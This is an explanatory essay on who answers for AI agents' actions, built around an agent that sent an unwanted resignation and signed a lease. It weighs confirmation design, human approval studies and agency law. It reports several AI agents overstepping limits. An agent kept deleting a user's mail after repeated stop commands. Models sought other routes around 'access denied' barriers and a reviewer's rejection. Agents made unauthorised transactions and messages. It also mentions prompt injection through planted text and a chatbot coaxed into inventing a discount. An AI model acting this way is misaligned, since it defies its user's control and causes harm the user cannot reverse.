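Ana's manager should phone the number in her personnel file, not one given in the email, since whoever wrote the email also chose that number. Replying by email is not enough, because the agent that sent the resignation can read the reply and confirm the resignation. On the phone, the manager should ask a question that is hard to misunderstand, such as "I have a letter here saying you're resigning on the 31st. Is that right?" If the manager only asks whether Ana sent an email yesterday, she may say yes while thinking of a different one.

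Hearing a voice no longer proves that a person is calling. Vogel mentions a case that came to light in October, in which an agent phoned a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. An institution should therefore call the customer rather than rely on an incoming call. Even then, an AI assistant might answer the customer's phone. For a large payment, the bank could ask the customer to approve it with a fingerprint in the bank's own app.

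A call-back works with any agent Ana uses, including one that logs in with her password and has no approval screen. It also gives her a second chance if she approved something carelessly on her phone.

How much work confirmation takes depends on how many messages an institution receives. A dental practice may get one resignation a year, and a five-minute call is well worth making to avoid acting on a mistaken one. A large bank would have to limit its calls to unusual payments. A benefits agency could text the claimant and send a letter to the address on file, and close an appeal only if the claimant hadn't objected within a week. People who can't use the phone should be able to choose another way to confirm beforehand.

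### An instruction that the agent lost

A confirmation rule can be a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the model usually follows, or a check in the surrounding software, which blocks the action until someone approves it. In February 2026, Summer Yue discovered how much the difference matters. She was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she worked on making AI systems do what people intend.

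Yue had asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026). The agent began deleting her mail anyway. A screenshot of the chat shows that she asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, over the next two minutes told it to stop, and at 6:03 wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

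Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by the time Yue killed its processes. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version. Her instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

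According to the website CoClaw, nobody has independently confirmed Yue's own diagnosis, and OpenClaw's documentation already described tools that pause for the user's approval. It isn't known whether she had set one up.

Afterwards the agent wrote to her that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. But that rule, like the instruction that had failed, was just text for the model to read. If the program connecting OpenClaw to her mailbox had refused every deletion she hadn't approved, the agent could have forgotten the instruction without deleting anything. Mail moved to Gmail's trash usually stays there for 30 days, so even a mass deletion may be recoverable, but an email sent to an employer can't be recovered in the same way.

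Companies have also relied on written instructions. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces part of the standing instructions that OpenAI gave Operator. OpenAI told it to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with effects outside the browser, such as a purchase or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. This is a good rule about when to ask, since it lets the agent work uninterrupted until it is about to do something with outside effects, but it still depended on the model following it.

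A software check covers only the route on which someone installed it. If Ana's mail connection blocks unapproved messages but the agent can also use a browser in which she is logged in, it may open her mailbox there and press "send". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this tendency, in which models doing simulated office work had just met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. Still, 19% is too high for a barrier that protects someone's job. When a separate reviewing model had just rejected an action, Astra never tried to get round the rejection, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs.

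Mail providers could make enforcement easier. Google has long offered a permission for reading Gmail that doesn't allow sending, but its permission for managing drafts also covers sending them. The maker of an agent that should only write drafts therefore has to enforce that limit in its own software. If Google split the drafts permission in two, an agent could leave Ana's resignation in her drafts folder without being able to send it, whatever happened to its instructions. Ana would then press "send" herself, which is the simplest form of confirmation.

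### Whether agents ask when they should

In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and counted how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have. The average was 92%, so roughly one action in twelve that needed approval would have gone ahead without it.

In a separate test, OpenAI gave a version of its agent without safeguards 100 prompts like those it expected from users. It found 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That estimate seems to assume that users notice the mistake when the agent asks them to confirm.

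Besides requiring confirmation, OpenAI made Operator pause on email sites whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and trained it to refuse banking transactions altogether. OpenAI's newer agents have much more freedom. In September 2026 the company launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and follow up by text message, email and Slack.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured how often its models caused unintended outcomes with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions that tells the agent when to pause for the user's approval. The models worked in realistic workplace software, including email, on tasks with vague instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Each task had a safe way to finish.

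| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy helped the older model a lot with transactions and noticeably less with messages. The newer model did better without the policy than the older one did with it, and adding the policy made little further difference. This may be because OpenAI had also trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it had less to learn from the policy.

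An agent could do well on this test by asking at the right moments, asking about everything, or choosing the safe route without asking, so these percentages aren't comparable with Operator's 92%. The tasks were also deliberately difficult, but a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions with the policy switched on is still a reason to put the final check outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, so Astra's figures no longer describe the company's newest model.

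The tests of dots are closer to Ana's situation because these agents work unattended for long periods. In 100 runs, OpenAI sent each dot 500 simulated emails, of which 166 contained an attack. None of the attacks succeeded, and in the runs that OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly told or asked the user instead of taking the risky action. Human testers had more success at first and found weaknesses in how dots sought confirmation. OpenAI revised the policy, which fixed the problem in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

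Long sequences of tasks still caused problems. In one test, a dot carried out a series of related tasks, and the limits on what it could do often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into another. With ten, it flagged 19.7%. None of the breaches was severe, but Ana's assistant might handle hundreds of tasks in a month.

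### Whether people read what they approve

Most of the recent evidence comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore also tested how people respond to dangerous commands.

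A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

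Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check that Claude Code uses in Auto mode. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that people had approved. People caught only six that the check had let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so human review would have added almost nothing to the automated check in this experiment.

This is a serious result for anyone who wants to rely on confirmation, but it may exaggerate the problem for a message like Ana's. The testers weren't protecting their own files or projects, and they were judging technical commands, which are harder to understand than a resignation. Anthropic also sells the product whose check it tested. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the check would have stopped a harmless one.

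An automated check also can't always determine what a person wants. Software can learn to recognise a command that wipes a disk, because the command is dangerous whoever runs it. But whether Ana's resignation should be sent depends on whether she wants to leave her job. A check might misread her remark about leaving at the end of the month just as the agent did, and let the resignation through because it seemed to match her instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

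Users seem to pay more attention when a request concerns something they care about. When Claude presents a plan for a task, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Part of the gap must arise because people can reject a sound plan to improve it but have no reason to reject a harmless command. Even so, a 39% rejection rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve everything they see.

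A plan can mislead people too. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He and colleagues (2025) had 248 participants use an AI agent for everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. Participants could step in both while the agent planned and while it carried out the plan. Their involvement helped in some cases, but they too easily trusted plans that merely seemed plausible, as the lease that Ana's agent signed would.

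Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users let the agent run without individual approvals about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often. Watching and interrupting makes sense for a coding task that takes an hour, but it wouldn't help Ana, because an email goes out in a single step.

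Research on older warnings found similar habits, though with large differences between designs. *Android Permissions* (Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions a phone app requested during installation. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked through 33% of the equivalent ones. Users of both browsers heeded most warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites.

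In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues used brain scans to study the same habit. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply the second time a person saw a warning, but fell less when the warning's appearance changed. An approval screen for a resignation should therefore look quite different from one for a calendar invitation.

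### Forty messages a day

People use agents to save time, and an agent that keeps asking questions saves less. Futurism complained that Operator's confirmations threw "a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts for its user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that if the agent asks about every action, the user can't start a large task and walk away.

Anthropic has since moved further from individual approvals. In October 2026 it announced that the automated check would replace approval of each action as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic mentioned no exception for email in the announcement.

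Advocates of confirmation can accept most of this, because they want approval for only a few kinds of message. Suppose Ana's agent sends 40 messages each working day, two of them consequential. If she has to approve all 40 and spends 20 seconds on each, approvals take her more than 13 minutes a day. Approving only the two takes 40 seconds. A cautious sorting model might also flag about one in twenty of the other 38 unnecessarily, which would add about two approvals a day.

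The saving in time is large, but the effect on errors depends on how well she reads the messages she is asked to confirm. Suppose ten of the 500 consequential messages in a year (2%) are wrong. If the agent recognises 92% of consequential messages, as Operator did in its test, it will on average ask her about 9.2 of the ten and send the other 0.8 without asking. The table does not include needless questions.

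| What the agent asks about | Questions a year | Wrong drafts she notices when asked | Wrong messages stopped | Wrong messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 messages a day | 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| The consequential ones it recognises | 460 | 17% | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| The same, on a screen that holds her attention | 460 | 80% | 7.4 | 2.6 |

The 5% and 17% come from the testers who judged commands, and the 80% is a guess at what a good screen might achieve with messages anyone can understand. On these assumptions, an agent that recognised every consequential message would stop less than one additional error a year, while getting Ana to read properly would stop almost six.

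Asking the user less often should help her pay attention, but it won't guarantee it. Even with two questions a day, 98% of the drafts she sees are fine, and she sees a wrong one only about every five weeks. By then she may be approving drafts without reading them. A designer could make her supply a detail rather than press a button. She might have to enter her last day at work before a resignation is sent, or type the payee's name before a transfer to a new payee. Someone who thinks she is leaving a committee would probably stop when asked for her last day at work.

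Careless approval could also leave Ana worse off than no approval because, like a signed authorisation record, it would be evidence against her. Suppose she taps "approve" on a screen that shows the leased equipment but puts the 12-month term behind a link. The company that designed the screen chose what to hide, so it would be unfair to let it use her approval to make her bear the whole loss.

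## Whether access to an account gives an agent apparent authority

If Ana taps "approve" on a badly designed screen, the leasing company can at least point to her approval, but her employer has only an email that her agent sent from her account. The employer would probably argue that Ana gave the agent apparent authority when she let it use that account.

The law recognises apparent authority because outsiders can't hear what people tell their representatives in private. Suppose a company makes someone its purchasing manager but tells her never to spend more than $5,000. If she buys a $20,000 machine, the supplier can usually hold the company to the sale, because the company gave her the title and the supplier couldn't have known about the limit. Ana's employer couldn't see her instructions either, which gives it an initial argument for apparent authority.

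US courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that no legislature enacted. Its section 2.03, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), requires that an outsider "reasonably believes the actor has authority" and that the belief be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The principal is the person for whom someone acts, and her manifestations are the words or conduct by which she conveys her assent. Ana's employer would therefore have to show four things:

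1. Ana said or did something to convey that the agent could act for her.
2. The employer believed that the agent had authority to resign for her.
3. That belief was reasonable.
4. The belief came from Ana's conduct and not just from the agent's.

### The employer believed that Ana wrote the email

When Ana connected the agent, she dealt with her mail provider and the agent's maker and told her employer nothing. But a principal can manifest authority indirectly. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a company officer's title on business cards and in an email signature. Outsiders may rely on such signs, and the company has to manage the risk that they mislead. Ana's employer could argue that a working mailbox is another such sign. The comparison is weak, though, because an address only identifies whose mailbox it is and doesn't indicate, as a title does, what someone may do.

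The second element is harder to satisfy. Ana's employer didn't know that an agent existed, so it can't have believed that the agent had authority. It believed that Ana had written the message herself.

*Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on AI agents and the law, takes the different view that a merchant reasonably believes an agent has authority because the order came through the user's authenticated account. But most merchants don't think this way. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* explains that online merchants treat a logged-in click as authorised because they assume a tight link between the action, the account and the person. A merchant who assumes this has formed no belief about a representative's authority.

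The employer can reasonably reply that if it believed Ana wrote the email, it must also have believed that she wanted to resign. It seems odd to protect the employer less because it was also wrong about who wrote the email. But the same reasoning would bind Ana to an email sent by a burglar who found her laptop open, and a burglar has no apparent authority. The agent differs from the burglar because Ana gave it access to her account. A court that relied on this difference would have to decide which messages she accepted responsibility for by giving the agent access.

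The Restatement covers the reverse mistake, in which an outsider thinks that a representative is acting for herself and doesn't know that a principal exists. Under section 2.06, the hidden principal can't rely on private limits on the representative's authority if an outsider who knew of the principal would reasonably have believed that the authority was wider. The law can therefore bind a principal even when the outsider had no belief about authority.

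A court could similarly ask what Ana's employer would have thought if the email had ended with "sent by Ana's AI agent". The employer would have accepted a reply about a meeting, but a sensible manager would have called her about a resignation. The lease of one ordinary machine is harder to classify as routine or drastic. This test would bind people to their agents' routine messages but usually not to drastic ones, which seems about right. However, a court that adopted it would be extending section 2.06 rather than applying it.

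The answer may also change as agents become more common. An employer that knows many of its staff let software write their email has less reason to assume that the sender approved any particular message.

### When a colleague or relative used the account

Courts have already decided several disputes in which one person used another's email address or login. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man who shared an office with Recovery Express used an email address at that company's domain to arrange a purchase of old railcars for scrap. CSX delivered more than $100,000 worth of railcars, was not paid, and sued Recovery Express. A federal court in Massachusetts ruled that an address at the company's domain did not, by itself, give him apparent authority to buy for the company.

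A German case from 2011 is closer to Ana's than the railroad case, because the highest bidder thought he was dealing with the account holder, while the railroad knew the name of the man it was dealing with. Someone had used a woman's eBay account to offer restaurant equipment at a starting price of €1, and she said that her husband had done it without her knowledge. The seller's side withdrew the offer the next day. The highest bidder sued her for about €33,000, the value of the equipment minus his bid.

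German courts apply the rules on agents by analogy when someone acts under another person's name, so the bidder didn't have to show that he believed he was dealing with a representative, but he still lost. The Federal Court of Justice held that the woman would be bound if she had authorised the offer, approved it afterwards or knowingly tolerated such use of her account. She could also be bound if such use had gone on long enough for her to notice and stop it. Carelessness with her password was not enough. The bidder also relied on eBay's terms, which made members responsible for everything done through their accounts, but the court held that those terms applied only between eBay and its members. By the same reasoning, the leasing company couldn't rely on a similar term in Ana's contract with her mail provider.

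In *Williams Group Australia v Crocker* (2016), somebody used a company director's account with an electronic signing service to put his signature on a personal guarantee. The director had never changed the password he received when a colleague set up the account. A supplier tried to enforce the guarantee, and the New South Wales Court of Appeal ruled for the director. The court held that having an account on a system his colleagues could get into did not amount to representing to the supplier that they could sign for him.

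These rulings favour Ana, but she gave her agent permission to send mail, whereas the German account holder and the Australian director had not agreed to let anyone use their accounts. The German rule on repeated use could also count against her. If the agent had messaged her employer every day for six months and she had let it continue, a court might hold her to the kinds of message it usually sent, though the resignation would still be the first of its kind.

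Statutes elsewhere differ. Under Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, unless the parties agree otherwise, a message binds its apparent sender only if she sent it or someone sent it with her authority, though the ordinary law of apparent authority still applies. India's Information Technology Act 2000 goes further and attributes a record to a person if it came from a system that she, or someone acting on her behalf, programmed to operate automatically. Ana programmed nothing, so an Indian court would have to decide whether the agent's maker had programmed it on her behalf.

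### Treating the agent as a tool

The employer could avoid the difficulty about belief by arguing that the software isn't legally an agent. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, says that a computer program can't be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under section 1.01, an agency relationship requires the agent's consent, which software can't give. On this view, the question of authority doesn't arise, because the software is a tool Ana used and what it produced is hers.

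*Artificial Acceptance*, by the English firm Cripps, reaches the same result. It classes an AI system as an instrument through which the user acts, and concludes that people must accept the risk of using a tool with some autonomy.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, also called an AI assistant a tool. Amazon had sued Perplexity over an assistant in its Comet browser that can shop for the user, relying on the main federal law against computer hacking. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and it lifted an order that had barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

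Ana's employer could cite this decision, but the court warned, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court was interpreting a criminal statute and, as Ropes & Gray note, left open whether a different technical design would change the result. Ana's agent made the bank transfer through her browser, much as Comet's assistant does when it shops, but it sent the resignation by giving her mail provider a token. A ruling that Ana visited a website through her assistant also wouldn't settle whether she agreed to everything the assistant did there.

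Comparing the agent to a tool also doesn't settle who was using it. If a thief signs a cheque with Ana's pen, the signature isn't hers. A stranger who takes over her agent by planting text for it to read is arguably in the same position as the thief.

Older courts disagreed about whether a sender was bound by a message that the telegraph company had changed by mistake. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a seller telegraphed an offer of timber at $2.10, and the company dropped the word "ten". Maine's highest court held him to $2.00 because he had chosen to send the offer by telegraph, but let him recover his loss from the company. An English court had ruled the other way in *Henkel v Pape* (1870). A telegraph clerk changed an order for "three" rifles to "the" rifles and the dealer shipped 50, but the customer had to pay for only three.

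Under the Maine approach, Ana would be responsible to her employer and could then claim against the agent's maker. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility if she can recover from the maker, but the terms of use may prevent it. The telegraph cases also differ from Ana's because a telegraph company had a definite text to transmit. When Ana's agent misreads her remark about a committee, a court has no correct version of the email to compare with the one the agent sent.

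### What scholars make of the comparison with human agents

Calling the software a legal agent rather than a tool would often reduce the user's liability. Ana may have to answer for whatever a tool produces, but a legal agent's acts bind her only within its actual or apparent authority, so she has a defence when it exceeds both.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under the common law. But Kolt points out that the Restatement qualifies its position with "at present" and cites only one article in support. Samir Chopra and Laurence White have argued for applying agency law to software, and Matthew Scherer has noted that agency law already deals with agents who use discretion and disobey. Anthony Bellia and Shawn Bayern have argued against applying it to software. Kolt takes no side on whether a court should apply agency law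 directly, and uses it mainly to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to software.

One of those problems is interpreting vague instructions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant whose employer says only that an urgent document must reach another city by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although two others charge $100 and $75. The employer probably has to reimburse the full amount, because actual authority includes what the assistant reasonably understood the instruction to allow.

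By that standard, a principal can be bound even when the agent misunderstood the instructions. If a sensible human assistant would have read "tell them I'm leaving at the end of the month" as an instruction to resign for Ana, the agent had actual authority and the resignation binds her. Most assistants would surely have asked first, though, and Kolt notes that a human agent may have a duty to seek clarification. Software may have no beliefs for a court to examine, so the court would have to ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions.

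Desai and Riedl don't recommend applying agency law directly to software. That law works partly through penalties, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter a program. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that when a human agent exceeds her authority, the outsider who relied on it can sue her. Ana's employer can't sue the software, so if the resignation doesn't bind Ana, the employer must absorb its costs or pursue the agent's maker. Desai and Riedl expect online shops to manage much of the problem by checking identity and payment details before they accept an order, but an ordinary email to an employer goes through no such check.

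*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper prepared for a 2026 machine-learning conference, distinguishes software that acts in its user's name from a company that undertakes to represent someone. According to the paper, a coding assistant that updates its user's blog has no agency relationship with the user because it "ghosts" under the user's name. Ana's agent also acted under her name when it resigned for her. In the paper's other example, a literary agency uses AI to pitch authors' work to publishers. The agency itself can be the legal agent, since a company can consent, own assets and pay damages.

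The maker of a personal assistant might fit the second description if it advertises that the assistant acts on the user's behalf. A court would then ask what Ana had authorised the company to do. But Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, warn that several companies may share control of one assistant, such as the developer that trained the model and the company that built the product around it. A user can't see or change most of these companies' instructions, so it is hard to say that the assistant works under the user's control, as agency law requires.

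### Carelessness with an account

The employer's better argument is probably estoppel, which stops a person from denying something she led someone else to believe. Section 2.05 of the Restatement covers a person who made no manifestation about authority but "intentionally or carelessly" caused an outsider to believe that a transaction was on her account. Ana's employer believed that the resignation was hers, so its failure to consider an agent is less of an obstacle here. The employer must also have had good reason for the belief and have changed its position for the worse, for example by hiring a replacement.

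Under estoppel, Ana's own conduct matters. A court could well call her careless if she switched off approvals after a warning that the agent might make mistakes, but probably not if she left them on and an attack bypassed them. It is harder to judge someone who connected a well-known assistant and kept its default settings. Thousands of sensible people do this, but tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that even a good agent sometimes exceeds its instructions.

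Courts haven't always accepted that carelessness with a means of signing is enough to bind its owner. In *Bank of Ireland v Evans' Charities* (1855), the trustees of a charity let their secretary keep the official seal, and he used it on forged documents to sell their stock. The House of Lords held that their carelessness was too remote from the forged transfers for them to lose the stock. A mailbox is perhaps the modern equivalent of the seal, and the German court took a similar view of the eBay password.

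US law on cheques is stricter. Under section 3-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, people whose carelessness substantially contributed to a forged signature can't rely on the forgery against a bank that paid in good faith. If the bank was careless too, the two share the loss. The section doesn't apply to email, but a court could borrow the idea. Suppose Ana's employer spent $6,000 finding a replacement and never called her. A court that found her one-third responsible would order her to pay $2,000.

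She might then keep her job. Open Casebook's *Estoppel*, a teaching text, treats the deal as binding, as it would be under apparent authority. But section 2.05 makes the careless person "subject to liability" for a transaction that was not otherwise hers, and a court could read this to mean that she must pay only for the harm. That reading suits a resignation, because $6,000 in hiring costs is a much smaller loss than a career.

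The approaches treat the four possible histories of Ana's resignation differently. The table assumes that she never told her employer about the agent.

| What happened | If the agent is a tool | If the agent is a legal agent | Under estoppel |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asked it to resign and regretted it | The resignation binds her | It binds her, because she gave actual authority | The employer doesn't need estoppel |
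| It misread her remark about a committee | It probably binds her | It binds her only if a reasonable assistant would have read the remark that way | She is liable if she was careless |
| She asked for a draft and it sent the email | It probably binds her | It probably doesn't bind her | She is liable if she was careless, for example in switching off approvals |
| A stranger's planted text made it resign | Unclear, because the stranger was arguably using the tool | It probably doesn't bind her | She is liable if she was careless, which is harder to show |

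### Why shop and airline chatbots are different

People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as proof that users must answer for their AI. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days. He bought a ticket and applied in time, but the airline refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

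Moffatt knew he was using the airline's chatbot, which the airline had put on its website to answer customers. If a court analysed the case as one of apparent authority, the airline's conduct would count as the manifestation and Moffatt's belief would be about the chatbot's authority, as the doctrine requires. Ana never presented her agent to her employer, which didn't know it was dealing with software.

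The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without taking reasonable care. The equivalent claim against Ana would be for compensation and would not by itself make the resignation valid.

In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should make businesses honour their chatbots' promises, because customers can't tell which promises are authorised. Hinojosa also describes a small British shop whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to invent a discount and raise it to 80%. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, but the shop cancelled it and returned the deposit. Presenting the chatbot as a customer-service channel helps the customer on the first element, but anyone who needs an hour to persuade a chatbot will struggle to show that they reasonably believed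 the shop had approved the price.

Ana could end up in the shop's position if she told the leasing company "my assistant will arrange this with you". That would convey that the agent could act for her, and a private instruction to collect quotes but sign nothing probably wouldn't protect her. Disconnecting the agent wouldn't be enough either. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized, so she would have to tell the company that the agent no longer acts for her.

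### What happens if Ana says nothing

Suppose Ana finds the resignation in her sent folder the next morning. Even if it didn't bind her when the agent sent it, she can make it binding by ratifying it. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes this in *Ratification* as a principal's one-sided expression of assent to an unauthorised act, and explains that it binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority from the start.

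Federal courts in the western US require a good deal of knowledge for ratification. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* refers to a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If Ana reads the email and tells her manager that her last day is the 31st, she has plainly made that decision. Silence is more ambiguous, but it can count if an outsider would reasonably take it as consent. Her objection becomes weaker the longer she acts as though she had resigned, for example by handing over her projects.

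The employer may have the same problem with ratification as with apparent authority. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* summarises a case in which a marketing firm sent an unlawful text message. The court held that the companies the message was meant to benefit couldn't have ratified it, because the firm was not their agent and had not claimed to be. An AI agent that writes as Ana doesn't claim to be her agent either. But this hardly matters if she has clearly confirmed the resignation, because she has then resigned in her own words.

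In *IO Moonwalkers v. Banc of America Merchant Services* (2018), a scooter seller denied signing a contract for card payments and said the other company's salesperson had signed it. Records from the signing service showed that someone with access to the seller's email had viewed the contract before and after the signing. The seller had also acted as though it had a contract. North Carolina's Court of Appeals held that the seller had ratified the contract, so it didn't matter who had signed.

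Such records would prove less against Ana, because her agent also has access to her email. If the agent opened the signed lease and filed it, the record would show the document as viewed even though Ana never saw it. Similarly, her manager might write "sorry to see you go" and the agent might reply "thank you". Neither the opened lease nor the reply would show that Ana made a conscious decision. Her using the leased machine for a month would be much better evidence, since the agent can't do that for her.

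Even if her silence does not ratify the message, she may be liable under the second part of section 2.05 if she knows that others believe the message is hers and might act on it, but takes no reasonable steps to tell them otherwise. In the English case *Greenwood v Martins Bank* (1933), a man discovered that his wife had forged his signature on cheques, and she persuaded him to keep quiet for about eight months. After her death he tried to recover the money, but the House of Lords rejected his claim because he should have told the bank, and his silence had deprived it of the chance to sue her while she was alive.

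If Ana phones her manager as soon as she finds the email, she rules out ratification by silence. She also limits any estoppel, because the employer can't claim that the email misled it into anything it does after her call. If the employer hasn't yet acted on the email, it has no loss to claim. But if the resignation took effect when it arrived, because the agent was her tool or had authority, she will need the employer's consent to withdraw it.

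If she says "I've changed my mind" on the phone, she implies that she meant to resign when the agent sent the email. If she never approved the email, she should say so, and follow up in writing from an account that the agent can't use.

### What a first appeal court would have to decide

According to ZwillGen, a US law firm, the Ninth Circuit said in the Amazon case that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who should be responsible for what AI agents do. The first appeals court to hear a case like Ana's will probably begin with UETA's requirement that the email be her act. If it holds that anything her tool sends is her act, it may not consider apparent authority at all. It would still have to decide how to treat emails sent after a stranger has taken over the tool.

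If a court treats the software as more than a tool, it will have to decide whether access to a mailbox gives the agent apparent authority in dealings with people who don't know about it. The cases on human account-sharing suggest that access alone doesn't. A court is unlikely to hold that someone who lets an assistant answer her email has authorized it to resign from her job. It might more easily find that she had accepted responsibility for routine orders and appointments, because an outsider who knew about the agent would expect it to handle those.

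The court would then have to decide whether carelessness is enough to hold her responsible, and whether she is bound by the resignation or must only pay for the harm it caused. Compensation seems fairer if the employer could have checked with a phone call. A supplier that has already delivered goods has a stronger claim to the price.

The outcome may also depend heavily on who has to prove what Ana told the agent. An employer relying on actual authority would normally have to prove it, though a judge could order Ana to produce her chat history and draw conclusions against her if she had deleted it after the dispute began. If the maker had erased its logs on a routine schedule before anyone complained, neither side might be able to show which of the four histories was true, in which case the party with the burden of proof would lose.

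## Whether a signature counts when the person never saw the document

Ana's employer could accept an unsigned resignation, but the leasing company probably needs her signature. Under section 2A-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a company generally can't enforce a lease of goods with total payments of $1,000 or more unless the customer or her authorised agent signed something in writing. Ana's payments total $3,600. The rule has exceptions, such as when the customer has already accepted the goods, but the morning after Ana's agent signed, the company has only the form.

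A person who never saw the document can't object merely that the signature is electronic. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* lists the rule against that objection among UETA's fundamental provisions. The definition of a signature gives the person a better argument. Docusign, which runs a widely used signing service, quotes both UETA and E-SIGN as requiring a sound, symbol or process "executed or adopted by a person with the intent to sign the record".

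The definition relies on intent because almost anything can serve as a signature. Courts accepted initials, rubber stamps and typed names long before email. Only intent separates a signature from a name that happens to be on the page, such as the one on a letterhead. Adobe, which sells signing software, suggests that signers show intent by drawing a signature with a mouse, typing their name or clicking a clearly labelled "Accept" button. Ana's agent can do all of these, but software is not a "person", so the company has to establish that Ana herself intended to sign.

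A signature can bind Ana to the lease even if she never read it. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner had signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading it, and an English court held her to the small print. US courts generally take the same view. But the café owner had decided to sign the form, while Ana may not have known the lease existed.

### Where the intent might lie

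A court could look for Ana's intent in three places:

- in the single act, so that she must have meant to sign this lease;
- in her earlier decision to let the agent sign things, which would cover later documents she never saw;
- in what the leasing company could reasonably infer from the signed form and from anything she had done.

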